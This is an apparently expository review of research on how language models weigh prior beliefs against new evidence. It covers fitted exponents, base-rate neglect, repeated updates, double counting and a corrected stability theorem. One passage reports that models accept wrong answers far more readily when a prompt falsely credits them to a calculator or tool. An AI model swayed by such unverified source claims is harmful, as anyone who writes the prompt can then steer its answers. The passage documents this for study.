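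The researchers also fitted several formulas to part of the data and measured their squared error, in log probabilities, on held-out problems. Compared with a baseline they call naive Bayes, a single fitted exponent reduced the error by 23%, separate exponents for prior and evidence by 17.2%, and an exponent fixed at 1 by 15%.

These results are hard to accept as they stand. An exponent of 1 is Bayes' rule, so it is unclear why it should beat a Bayesian baseline by 15%. The result for separate exponents is even stranger, because that formula includes the single exponent as a special case. It can therefore never fit the training data worse, and with thousands of observations, one extra coefficient should add very little error on new data. Elsewhere in the same version, Farmer and colleagues write that separate exponents occasionally gave slightly lower error than the single one, as one would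 expect. They prefer the single exponent partly because it varies less between prompts, but a stable estimate can still misdescribe a model that weights its prior and the evidence differently.

### Whether α measures calibration or accuracy

In the first version, Farmer and colleagues state that α measures neither calibration nor accuracy. This is true by definition, since a calibrated model can have almost any exponent if its priors are wrong. The calibration table in that version compares different confidence signals with one another, so it does not test the statement. A test would have to compare exponents with calibration across models or prompts.

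The first experiment also could not have offered much of a test, because accuracy was above 99%, which left almost no variation for an exponent to predict. Calibration in such data depends mainly on whether the model's confidence is close to 99%. A model that starts from even priors and has an exponent of 1.163 finishes at 94% confidence. It would count as over-updating under the researchers' encoding, but as underconfident by about five points when compared with the outcomes.

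The revised version does compare exponents with calibration. Its full results for the four ways of prompting mentioned earlier are:

| Prompting | Exponent | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| With a verifier | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| With retrieved documents | 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| With aggressive evidence scaling | 1.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

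All three error measures rise with the exponent, but the exponent changes too little for over-updating alone to explain the increases in the table. With four options and no other change in the model's updating, raising the exponent from 1.03 to 1.26 moves the probability of its top answer by at most about eight percentage points. The shift approaches that maximum only when the top answer's Bayesian posterior is close to 68% and the other three answers are equally probable. Yet the average calibration error rises by ten points. Questions with ten options allow shifts of up to about 13 points, but again only for particular posteriors.

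The Brier score is more informative. When a probability changes, the expected Brier score changes by the size of that change multiplied by the sum of the old and new gaps between probability and frequency. With the two ECEs as those gaps, the exponent could add at most about 0.083 × (0.11 + 0.21), or 0.03, on four-option questions, but the score rises by 0.12. Most of the deterioration must therefore have another source, such as misleading documents or less accurate answers. The table omits accuracy, so a reader can't tell which.

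Four prompts that differ in several ways cannot show whether a higher exponent worsens calibration. A better test would hold the questions and the evidence fixed, vary only how strongly the prompt encourages the model to respond, and report accuracy and calibration before and after each update.

### How wording changes an update

The exponent also depends on how a prompt introduces the evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short descriptions of scenes and asked how probable a statement about each scene was. The prompt then added a sentence that human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The test covered 15 configurations, each a model with its settings and the software used to run it.

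When the prompt presented the sentence as something learned, answers moved an average of between 16.1 and 28.9 percentage points in the expected direction. Attributing the sentence to "someone" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average fell from 25.3 points to about 20. A researcher who encoded both versions at the same strength would generally find a smaller evidence exponent for the version attributed to someone.

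A model can reasonably update less on hearsay than on a stated fact, but the update should still go in the same direction. Jhang found that models moved in the wrong direction more often when the information was reported than when it was stated as fact. One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the added sentence is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, went from 80% to 0% when this was stated as fact, but from 80% to 100% when "someone" said it. Jhang suggests that models may have learned that "someone said" often signals that the speaker doubts the claim, but did not test this explanation.

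None of this shows whether the updates were too large or too small. The annotators marked only the direction each sentence should move the probability, and Jhang makes no claim about the right amount. The measurements are also in percentage points, so converting them into exponents requires the individual answers.

In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B gave probabilities that differed by 9.6 points on average when asked the same question twice, against 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A gap of about 10 points can be large in log-odds. Answers of 80% and 90% differ by 0.81, as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 would justify. Noise of this kind in the prior also biases a regression, because random error in an explanatory variable pulls its coefficient towards zero. If the true prior log-odds vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's answers add independent noise with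 a standard deviation of 0.5, the regression recovers only 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the prior exponent, so a Bayesian model would appear to neglect base rates. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the bias.

### How the answer format changes an update

Asking for a single probability produces many extreme answers. About 30% of Qwen3-8B's answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, which leaves little room to measure a further move in the same direction. Jhang therefore also asked for five estimates, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. The share of extreme answers fell in every configuration, to about 4% for Qwen3-8B.

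For some models, much of the update disappeared too. The average movement of OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, dropped from 20.0 points to 6.3. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the change was only half a point, within the range of chance. The result also depends on how the researcher summarises the replies. Compared with a single direct answer, the movement of gpt-oss-120b was 5.9 points smaller when its five estimates were averaged equally, 2.3 points smaller when they were averaged with the model's own weights, and 1.7 points larger when only the estimate with the most weight was used.

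Determining which format is better requires problems with a known Bayesian answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared four formats on such problems, using four models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B. Answers were off by an average of 5.05 percentage points when the models gave one number directly and 0.76 when they worked through the arithmetic first. Asking for five estimates raised the average error to 7.75 points, and asking for weights as well raised it to 10.51.

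That last increase arose because asking for weights led the models to produce worse estimates. When Jhang gave equal weight to the same five estimates instead, the error changed by about 0.05 points. Changing the answer scale from 0–100 to 0–13 also raised the models' average error by 6.8 points after conversion to percentages. Part of any measured departure from Bayes' rule may therefore be a failure to calculate or express the answer, and that part would shrink if the model had space to work out the answer.

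The November study also contains a cleaner estimate of the prior exponent than Farmer and colleagues had. In 20 scenarios, the prompt gave a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and a test's error rates, which implied a likelihood ratio of 9 or 16. Because the ratio stays the same while the base rate changes, the prior exponent is the slope of the posterior log-odds against the prior log-odds, and the evidence affects only the height of the line. There is also no dispute about encoding, and the priors are far from even.

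When the models gave a single probability, the slope was within about 0.002 of 1 in all six configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3-8B. With five weighted estimates, the slope for Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 0.06 lower, and its average error rose by one percentage point. Averaging percentages may have contributed, because it pulls low probabilities upwards. For example, the mean of 4% and 16% is 10%, while their midpoint in log-odds is about 8%. The test changed the request and the averaging together, so it can't separate their effects.

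A slope of 1 in these scenarios mainly shows that the models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies every number the rule needs. In a separate exploratory test, Jhang embedded similar numbers in prose and asked for one estimate. Qwen3-8B was off by 26 percentage points on average across five answer scales, while gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, was off by less than 0.1 points. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the prose may not be the only cause of Qwen3-8B's errors.

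## Separate weights for prior belief and new evidence

Jhang's base-rate problems varied the prior and kept the likelihood ratio fixed, which gave a clean estimate of the prior exponent. Estimating the evidence exponent as well requires varying both. Suppose patients with a prior of 20% or 80% take the earlier test, which has a likelihood ratio of 9 when positive and 1/9 when negative. The table compares Bayes' rule with two models, one with a prior exponent of 0.6 and the other with an evidence exponent of 0.6. Each model's other exponent is 1.

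| Prior | Test | Bayes' rule | Prior exponent 0.6 | Evidence exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Positive | 69% | 80% | 48% |
| 80% | Positive | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| 20% | Negative | 3% | 5% | 6% |
| 80% | Negative | 31% | 20% | 52% |

After the same test result, the log-odds for the two priors should differ by 2.77. In the model with a prior exponent of 0.6, they differ by only 1.66, and dividing 1.66 by 2.77 gives the exponent, 0.6. Comparing positive and negative results at the same prior likewise gives the evidence exponent.

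When the prior and the test agree, base-rate neglect (a prior exponent below 1) and conservatism (an evidence exponent below 1) look almost identical. When they conflict, base-rate neglect moves the answer towards the test result, while conservatism keeps it near the prior. Only the conservative model ranks the wrong answer first here, in both cases of conflict.

### Choosing between bingo cages

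Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed experiments in which people faced such conflicts, then gave the same problems to ChatGPT. In the main version, two thirds of the balls in cage A and half of those in cage B carry the letter N. The experimenter selects a cage at random, with a known probability of choosing A, and draws six balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. The participant then says which cage the balls came from.

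The statistical model has two stages. The participant forms a belief p that the cage is A, following a version of Grether's regression whose constant measures any bias towards one cage, and then chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(1 − 2p)/σ])

where σ measures the randomness of the choice.

As in Grether's experiment, choices reveal the ratio of the exponents much better than their size. Mu and colleagues show that exponents of 0.8 with σ = 0.2 produce almost the same choices as exponents of 0.008 with σ = 0.002. They therefore define conservatism as giving more weight to the prior than to the sample, and the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge by how well a sample resembles its possible source, as giving more weight to the sample. Someone with exponents of 0.9 for the prior and 0.5 for the evidence would count only as conservative, although both exponents are below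 1.

For 221 students in California, the estimated weights were 2.38 for the evidence and 1.86 for the prior. When the researchers modeled the randomness in the students' beliefs instead of their choices, the same data gave weights of 1.05 and 0.97. The higher estimates are therefore poor evidence that the students over-updated.

An average also hides differences between people. Among 79 students in Wisconsin, about 32% weighted the prior and the sample almost equally, 24% gave more weight to the prior, and 44% to the sample.

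Mu and colleagues measure how much these errors matter by decision efficiency, which is a participant's chance of choosing the right cage divided by a Bayesian's chance. With a prior of 60% for A and three N balls out of six, the posterior for A is 51%, so choosing B lowers the chance of being right by only three points. With a prior of 70% and four N balls, the posterior is 77%, and choosing B lowers the chance by 53 points. The Wisconsin students made the Bayesian choice only about 82% of the time but had an efficiency of 96.5%, because most of their mistakes came when the two cages were almost equally likely. Efficiency was 93% in California, and 96% and 91% in two experiments that asked people for probabilities.

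GPT-3.5 was 12.1% less efficient than people on the Wisconsin problems and 21.9% less efficient on the harder problems that required a probability. GPT-4 performed about as well as people, and GPT-4o did better than people by 1% on the Wisconsin problems and 3.5% on the harder ones. In a limited test, o1's efficiency was close to 100%.

GPT-3.5's written reasoning often ignored the prior. With a 60% prior on A and three N balls, it almost always chose B, which the balls alone favour. But it also often chose B after four N balls with priors of 60% and 70% on A, when the prior and the sample both favoured A. Positive exponents on the prior and the evidence can't produce that mistake unless there is also a separate bias towards B. GPT-4 usually recognised that Bayes' rule applied but made algebraic errors, and it gave the prior more weight than the sample. GPT-4o weighted the two almost equally.

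Those results are now mainly of historical interest. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested newer models on invented proteins, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. In each problem, the model is given a prior over several classes of protein and has to update the probabilities as experimental results arrive. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed posteriors exactly when there was an exact formula, and those that could run code closely approximated the others. Exact posteriors across varied problems require both exponents to be 1.

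Weaker agreement with Bayes' rule is harder to interpret. In the persuasion game that Cheng and colleagues used, large models' answers correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors, and still deviated from them when the models were prompted to follow Bayes' rule. A correlation can't determine the exponents, because if both were 0.5 instead of 1, a model's log-odds would still correlate perfectly with the Bayesian ones.

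### Coin flips and wrong priors

Outside such problems, a prompt rarely supplies the prior. Gupta and colleagues examined the priors of small open models by having them complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 different wordings. Every model favoured heads. When the prompt stated how often the coin landed on heads, models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, largely regardless of the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when that figure was 0% or 100%.

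Showing the models actual flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved their predictions, although even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the coin's bias. Larger models in the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were no better at this than smaller ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error came from wrong priors and that the updates were broadly Bayesian.

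Their comparison treats a prior as if the model had already seen a heads and b tails. After k heads in n new flips, Bayes' rule predicts heads with probability

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

A model that starts with seven imaginary heads and three imaginary tails predicts a 70% chance of heads. After seeing two heads in ten flips, it should predict 9/20, or 45%. A model that starts with one of each should predict 3/12, or 25%, after the same flips. Both have updated correctly, and the 20-point difference comes entirely from their priors.

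But a prediction of 70% doesn't show how firmly the model holds it. If the prior is equivalent to seeing 70 heads and 30 tails, the same ten flips should lower the prediction only to 65%. *Same Answer, Different Future* distinguishes a belief's content (the prediction) from its weight (how firmly the model holds it). A researcher who can freely choose the weight could describe a move to either 45% or 65% as Bayesian, so they need independent evidence of the weight before blaming a poor prediction on the prior.

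The updates also departed from Bayes' rule more than the paper's conclusion suggests. To fit the models' predictions, Gupta and colleagues multiplied a and b by a discount factor before adding each flip, which roughly amounts to using a prior exponent below 1 at every step. Bayes' rule requires a factor of 1, but the best fits ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Once the initial prior has faded, the factor of 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B limits the retained evidence to the equivalent of about eight flips. The factor of 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version limits it to about two. Either discount would also erase almost all of the original prior within about 20 flips, so a wrong prior can hardly explain the errors that remained after 100.

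### When the prompt states a base rate

A model can give the wrong weight to a prior stated in its prompt. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He tested each model both after pretraining alone (the base model) and after post-training. Each prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. Since the text was the same in both prompts, the log-odds of "AI" should have risen by 2.77 from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt. The prior exponent is the measured rise divided by 2.77.

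The base models' log-odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the proper amount. If a text contained no clue to its author, the answer should move from 20% to 80%. An exponent of 0.51 would move it only from 33% to 67%, and an exponent of 0.06 only from 48% to 52%.

After post-training, five of the six models had exponents that were too high, from 1.3 to 3.9. The largest exponent would move the answer on the same text from 0.4% to 99.6%. A model with that exponent would be right 80% of the time on such texts by naming the more common source, but its confidence would be almost 20 points too high. The exception was the reasoning version of OLMo 3, whose exponent stayed at about 0.4. Wording also affected the exponent, which fell from 3.8 to 2.0 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the prompt gave the human share before the AI share.

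Part of this change resembles a higher joint exponent. Post-training made the log-odds more extreme in general, including the differences between texts of the same kind. The standard deviation among such texts rose from 0.21–0.53 in the base models to 0.61–2.89. Measured in these standard deviations, the effect of the base rate rose only from 0.9–3.3 to 2.0–5.3. Temperature scaling could correct the general exaggeration but not a change in the relative weight of the base rate. This relative weight rose in five models with the original wording, but in only one of the two overshooting models that Laubrock retested with the alternative wording.

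The models also made poor use of the evidence in the texts. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated human from AI writing well, yet several models rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Those models' evidence exponent would be negative if measured against the texts' true origins. On average, post-training made the models worse at distinguishing the texts, though not in every comparison.

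Updates can also be large without following the evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain compared 1,084 of Llama 3.1 70B's beliefs in two-player poker with exact Bayesian posteriors. The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, which the researchers describe as severe base-rate neglect. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

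These updates imply an evidence exponent of about 0.2 to 0.4, not three to six, if the spreads differ by the same factor as the sizes. The exponent is a regression slope, which equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so it lies between 0.06 × 3 and 0.06 × 6. The model's beliefs changed a great deal, but the changes were only weakly related to the strength of the evidence.

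### When someone proposes an answer

A model often receives evidence as an answer from a user, a search engine or another program. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied this in more than ten million trials with twelve open models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the question is 4 × 28 + 15 and a calculator reports 137, although the correct answer is 127.

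The researchers read the model's token probabilities for the possible answers before and after the proposal. They describe the change with this law:

probability of y after ∝ (probability of y before)^w × exp(tilt of y)

Here w is the prior exponent, which Kawada and Kellis call the prior weight. The tilt is an extra push towards the proposed answer, and it is zero for every other answer. For the proposed answer against any rival, the law becomes

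log-odds after = w × log-odds before + tilt

Suppose the model initially assigns 127 six times the probability of 137, and the proposal has a tilt of 3. With w = 1, 137 becomes 3.3 times as probable as 127. With w = 0.4, it becomes 9.8 times as probable, because the lower weight reduces the effect of the initial odds favouring 127. If the initial odds had favoured 137, w = 0.4 would have given 137 a lower probability than w = 1.

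For a Bayesian, w is 1 and the tilt is

log [r / ((1 − r) × e)]

where r is the probability that the source is right, and e is the probability that it reports 137 when it makes a mistake and the truth is 127. If the source is right 90% of the time and picks evenly among nine wrong answers, the ratio is 0.9/(0.1 × 1/9) = 81 and the tilt is 4.4. The model's prior doesn't appear in the tilt because the term with w has already counted it.

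To estimate w, the researchers proposed several wrong answers to the same question and measured the slope of the final log-odds against the initial log-odds. A tilt that is the same for every proposal doesn't affect this slope. The method therefore avoids the evidence encoding that determined much of Farmer and colleagues' result.

In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. Across 51 combinations of model and subject, including word problems, logic and physics, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Every model gave its initial preferences less weight than the benchmark requires.

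Kawada and Kellis include the source's pattern of errors in their formula, but their benchmark of 1 assumes that this pattern is unrelated to the model's preferences. A proposed answer that looks plausible to the model may also be a mistake that the source often makes, which makes the proposal weaker evidence. If e were proportional to the square root of the model's own probability for each wrong answer, a perfectly Bayesian model would have a slope of 0.5.

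The effect of the source suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Across models, w was between 0.30 and 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and between 0.00 and 0.44 when a tool did, and every model had a lower w for the tool. Gemma 4 E4B, for example, kept 60% of its initial log-odds when a user proposed the answer and none when a tool did. But a calculator's errors should resemble a language model's less than a person's do, so the correct exponent should be closer to 1 for a tool than for a user.

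The models also adopted a wrong answer more often when the user attributed it to a calculator than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of 17.6 percentage points. They had no proof that anyone had used a calculator, so anyone who can write that part of the prompt can gain the same influence.

The prior still matters when its exponent is low. Gemma 4 31B adopted its own most common wrong answer in 65.4% of trials when someone proposed it, versus 6.4% for comparable wrong answers it had never produced. A source that makes the same mistakes as the model is therefore more likely to mislead it than one that makes the same number of random mistakes.

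The tilts were large, ranging from 7 to 36 on the natural-log scale. A tilt of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which could be reasonable if the source is reliable and there are many possible wrong answers. A tilt of 36 multiplies them by about four quadrillion. The law is only approximate because some of the tilt spread to answers near the proposed one.

Kawada and Kellis also tested what happens when two messages propose the same answer. If the sources are independent, Bayes' rule adds their log likelihood ratios in full. The second message had less effect on the models, as the law predicts, because they discounted their prior belief, including the effect of the first message. They discounted an exact repeat much more heavily, which is appropriate because a copy is not independent evidence.

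### Why models adopt answers they reject

In one set of problems, the models had to find true or false values that would satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Checking proposed values is easy, though finding them can be hard. When the prompt proposed values that broke at least one clause, all twelve models adopted them in 93% to 100% of trials. Kawada and Kellis then asked the models to judge the same proposals in a separate task, with room to work through them. Eleven models rejected at least 90% of the proposals. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them, even though it had adopted every one when solving the problems.

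A model that rejects everything also has a high rejection rate, so the researchers tested whether the models could judge individual clauses. With valid and invalid cases weighted equally, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 53%, close to chance. Poor judgment of clauses therefore explains some of the adoption, but not adoption by the models that judged them well.

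In the law, a model's own check can add to or subtract from the tilt. The check contributes the log-odds of its verdict multiplied by a gain, which measures how much the model uses the verdict when it answers. On the logic problems, the gain was close to zero. A model could recognise a bad answer when asked to judge it, but this ability had almost no effect when it was asked for a solution.

One likely reason is that most models didn't check. In tests on physics and molecular biology, ten of the twelve models wrote a median of at most 33 tokens of working, of an allowed 4,096. Gemma 4 31B wrote more, and it adopted wrong answers 45% of the time in the third of trials with the least working and 21% of the time in the third with the most.

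A network may contain the result of a check without that result affecting its answer. Kawada and Kellis could read a signal for whether the proposal was valid from Llama 3.1 8B's internal state, but changing that signal had almost no effect on the answer. A similar change in Gemma did affect the answer. Llama's adoption of the proposed number fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attached the same number to an unrelated problem, so Llama was not simply repeating any number in the prompt.

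### What a proposed answer does to accuracy

A low prior exponent combined with a large tilt can change the top answer, which a joint exponent cannot do. The effect on accuracy depends on how well the model would have done alone. On arithmetic questions that models could almost never solve, a wrong proposal close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, probably because the tilt also made the correct answer more likely. On questions they would usually have answered correctly, the same kind of proposal lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 22.4%.

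Whether a source helps overall also depends on how often it is right. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, R its accuracy when the source is right, and W its accuracy when the source is wrong. If R is greater than W, consulting the source raises accuracy only when the source is right more often than

(G − W) / (R − W)

With G at 76.3%, W at 22.4% and R at, say, 95%, the threshold is 74%. A source that is right 70% of the time would then lower the model's accuracy to 73%.

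A Bayesian that knows how reliable a source is can't expect to lose accuracy by consulting it, because it can disregard weak advice. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, Kawada and Kellis estimate accuracy losses of up to 21 and 26 percentage points compared with a Bayesian that has the same prior. Ignoring all advice would not be a good remedy, because in all nine models, always consulting a source that was right 80% of the time gave better accuracy than never consulting it, averaged over questions of varying difficulty.

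### Why other designs give exponents near 1

The estimates of the prior exponent differ widely, but so do the tasks behind them:

| Study | Where the prior comes from | Evidence | Prior exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jhang's base-rate problems | Number in the prompt | Test with stated error rates | About 1 |
| Laubrock, base models | Number in the prompt | Text to judge | 0.06 to 0.51 |
| Laubrock, post-trained models | Number in the prompt | Text to judge | 0.4 to 3.9 |
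| Kawada and Kellis, arithmetic | Model's own answer probabilities | Proposed answer | 0.20 to 0.65 |

Only Jhang's problems supply every number needed to apply Bayes' rule. In the authorship task, the prompt gives the prior as a number, but the model must judge the strength of the evidence. In the arithmetic task, the prompt gives neither the prior nor the source's reliability as a number. Success on Jhang's problems therefore doesn't show that a model will weight its own beliefs correctly.

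The joint exponents near 1 that Farmer and colleagues found are compatible with a low prior exponent, because many of their priors were close to even. Suppose a model has a prior exponent of 0.4 and an evidence exponent of 1.16, and a verifier supports one of four answers with a likelihood ratio of 27. The joint exponent then depends on where the model started:

| Prior on the verified answer | Prior on each rival | Joint exponent |
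|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1.54 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.16 |
| 85% | 5% | 0.81 |

A set of questions with mixed priors could give an average near 1 even though the model discounts its prior by more than half.

Estimates also differ because of how the probabilities are measured. Jhang notes that stated probabilities cluster near 0% and 100%, which hides some updates. Token probabilities vary with prompt wording, which can add noise to the measured prior and so lower its estimated exponent.

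Both lines of research include Llama 3.3 70B. Farmer and colleagues used its token probabilities on science questions as a check, while Kawada and Kellis found that its prior exponent on arithmetic was 0.85 when a proposal came from a user and 0.44 when it came from a tool. The tasks were too different to compare the results directly. A decisive test would give one model the same questions, with deliberately uneven priors and a verifier whose error rates are stated in the prompt, then estimate the prior and evidence exponents with and without written reasoning.

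## Revising a belief many times

Language models often revise the same answer several times, for example after each round of checking. Farmer and colleagues mostly measured single updates and found joint exponents close to 1, but repeated updates can turn a small departure from 1 into a large one.

### The same evidence, again and again

Suppose a model updates on a piece of evidence, then receives the same evidence again and updates in the same way. Let Lₜ be its log-odds after t rounds and E the log likelihood ratio of the evidence. With two possible answers and a joint exponent α,

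Lₜ₊₁ = α(Lₜ + E)

The log-odds stop changing at the fixed point, where L* = α(L* + E), so

L* = αE / (1 − α)

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update gives

Lₜ₊₁ − L* = α(Lₜ − L*)

If α is between 0 and 1, each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point L* by α, so the model approaches L* from any starting probability other than 0% or 100%. With more than two answers, the log ratio between any two of them behaves the same way. The final probabilities are proportional to the evidence raised to the power α/(1 − α), so they don't depend on the prior.

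The table shows how a model with a joint exponent of 0.5 revises its beliefs about three patients with different priors. The evidence is the earlier positive test, which has a likelihood ratio of 9.

| | Prior 1% | Prior 20% | Prior 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 round | 23% | 60% | 93% |
| After 2 rounds | 62% | 79% | 92% |
| After 5 rounds | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Limit | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Correct if every round repeats one test | 8% | 69% | 99.4% |
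| Correct after 5 independent tests | 99.8% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

An ideal reasoner counts a repeated test once, so its probability doesn't change after the first round. If the tests are independent, it adds 2.20 to the log-odds each time and approaches certainty. The model instead settles at 90% for all three patients, including the one whose correct probability is 8%, so a stable revision process can still settle on the wrong probability.

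Stability doesn't imply caution either. With a joint exponent of 0.84, the power α/(1 − α) is 5.25, so the model ends up counting the same test more than five times, and its belief approaches 99.999%.

With an exponent of 1, the odds grow without limit. The patient with the 20% prior goes to 69%, 95% and 99.5% in three rounds, which is correct for three independent tests but wrong for three readings of the same result. With an exponent of 1.16, the probabilities are 72%, 97% and 99.9%. There is still a fixed point, at odds of about one in eight million, but the model moves away from it. If a model started below those odds, each positive test would make it more confident that the patient was healthy.

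### Whether models recognise copies

To update correctly over many rounds, a model has to account for how much of each message is new. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* with problems that have an exact answer. Two sources each make three reports about a hidden yes-or-no state, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. A source's reports may be independent, partly dependent or copies of each other. The prompt gives all the parameters needed to calculate the posterior.

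Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if they are independent and as one if they are copies. At the two intermediate levels of dependence, they should count as 1.70 and 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched both intermediate values to within 0.002. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave weights of about 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 as dependence rose from none to complete, so it counted three copies as nearly three separate reports. With an even prior and no other evidence, a weight of 2.9 would give 86% where the correct answer is 65%. Haiku ran with its reasoning switched off, whereas Opus and Sol could reason briefly, which may explain much of the difference.

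Shao and colleagues found that telling Haiku to count each source once reduced its mean squared distance from the correct posterior by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made them discard good evidence and raised their error on independent reports by 0.044. All six reports appeared in a single prompt, so these results show whether models can recognise dependence when it is spelled out, but not whether they would notice it over a long conversation.

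### The stability theorem and its correction

The first version of the study by Farmer and colleagues contained a theorem about repeated updates with a joint exponent between 0 and 1. It correctly gives the fixed point and correctly says that the probabilities converge on it. It also gives a rate, in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution p is from the fixed point p*:

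D(p ‖ p*) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p*ᵢ)

According to the theorem, each round reduces the divergence to at most α² times its previous value. This is false in general. One counterexample has two answers, evidence that favours neither, an exponent of 0.5 and a starting probability of 99.9% for one answer. The fixed point is 50%. The update takes the square root of the odds, which fall from 999 to 31.6, so the probability falls to 96.9%. The divergence falls from 0.685 to 0.556, but the theorem's bound is a quarter of 0.685, or 0.171.

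The error is in the step that bounds the squared distance in log-odds by twice the divergence divided by the smallest probability at the fixed point. In this example the bound is 2.7, but the squared distance is 47.7. The bound fails because divergence from an even split between two answers never exceeds log 2, about 0.693, while log-odds have no upper limit.

The theorem would still be false if α² were replaced with a larger factor below 1. As the starting probability approaches 100%, the divergences before and after the update both approach 0.693, so their ratio approaches 1. The published rate is a good approximation close to the fixed point. From a start of 60%, the probability falls to 55% and the divergence falls from 0.0201 to 0.0051, almost exactly a quarter of its earlier value. But language models often state probabilities near 0% or 100%, where the approximation is worst. The version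 derived above, in which each round multiplies the distance in log-odds by α, always holds.

The first version also presents the update as the solution to an optimisation problem, in which the new probabilities q balance closeness to the prior against fit to the evidence. The problem amounts to minimising

α × D(q ‖ prior) − Σ qᵢ log(evidence for i)

The solution, however, is a different rule:

posterior of i ∝ prior of i × (evidence for i)^(1/α)

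Its prior exponent is 1 and its evidence exponent is 1/α. At α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, as it should be, but at α = 0.5 it squares the likelihood ratio instead of taking a square root. The patient with a 20% prior would go to 95%, compared with 60% under the joint exponent. With repeated evidence, the log-odds would grow by E/α every round, without any fixed point, so the stability theorem doesn't apply to the rule that this objective produces. An objective that does produce the joint exponent is

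Σ qᵢ log qᵢ − α Σ qᵢ (log prior of i + log evidence for i)

Here α multiplies the prior and the evidence together. The remaining term rewards spreading probability over several answers.

### Exponents over several rounds

Farmer and colleagues also tested repeated revision. In the first version, they took GPT-4 through seven rounds and estimated a separate joint exponent for each round, which fell from 0.84 to 0.54. The single-step estimates came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 under a different procedure, so the gap between those estimates and GPT-4's can't be attributed to repetition.

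The revised version reduces this problem by repeating the test on GPT-5.2 with the same prompt template, candidate answers and method of producing evidence in every round. Later rounds often had lower exponents, but individual problems varied widely. Each round used newly generated evidence, and its value depends on how much it overlapped with the evidence from earlier rounds.

A perfectly rational model can produce an exponent that falls over successive rounds, so a falling exponent doesn't necessarily mean that a model is growing more resistant to evidence. Suppose four answers start out equally probable and a verifier supports one of them with a likelihood ratio of 27, as in the study's main encoding. The table shows the exponents a researcher would calculate for two hypothetical models, assuming that each round brings new evidence.

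| Round | Model that recognises a repeat and ignores it | Model that counts every round but never states more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 3 and later | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The model in the middle column updates correctly to 90% and stays there. Under the researcher's formula, the log ratio between the top answer and each rival should double in each round from the second on. It stays the same, so the calculated exponent is 0.5. The model in the last column treats every message as new but reaches the top of the percentage scale. Either behavior could explain GPT-4's fall from 0.84 to 0.54, as could real forgetting.

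For the same reason, the product of the exponents doesn't measure how much of its original opinion a model has kept. If GPT-4's exponent fell evenly over the seven rounds, the product would be about 0.07, which suggests that 93% of the initial log-odds had vanished. For the model that ignores repeats, the product would be under 0.02, though it has forgotten nothing. To distinguish forgetting from correctly ignoring repeats, a researcher would have to vary the starting prior and check whether it still affects the final answer.

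### When forgetting is useful

If each round brings different evidence, a joint exponent below 1 makes the final belief depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a model with an exponent of 0.5 starts at 50% and sees a positive test with a likelihood ratio of 9, then a negative one with a ratio of 1/9. It ends at 37%. With the tests in the opposite order, it ends at 63%. Bayes' rule gives 50% in either order, because it multiplies the starting odds by both 9 and 1/9.

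The order in which evidence arrives can affect a language model's final beliefs. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) had models estimate an unknown function from a handful of observations, given one at a time with the most informative first, the least informative first or in random order. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, ended in the same state whatever the order, but the language models could end in different states.

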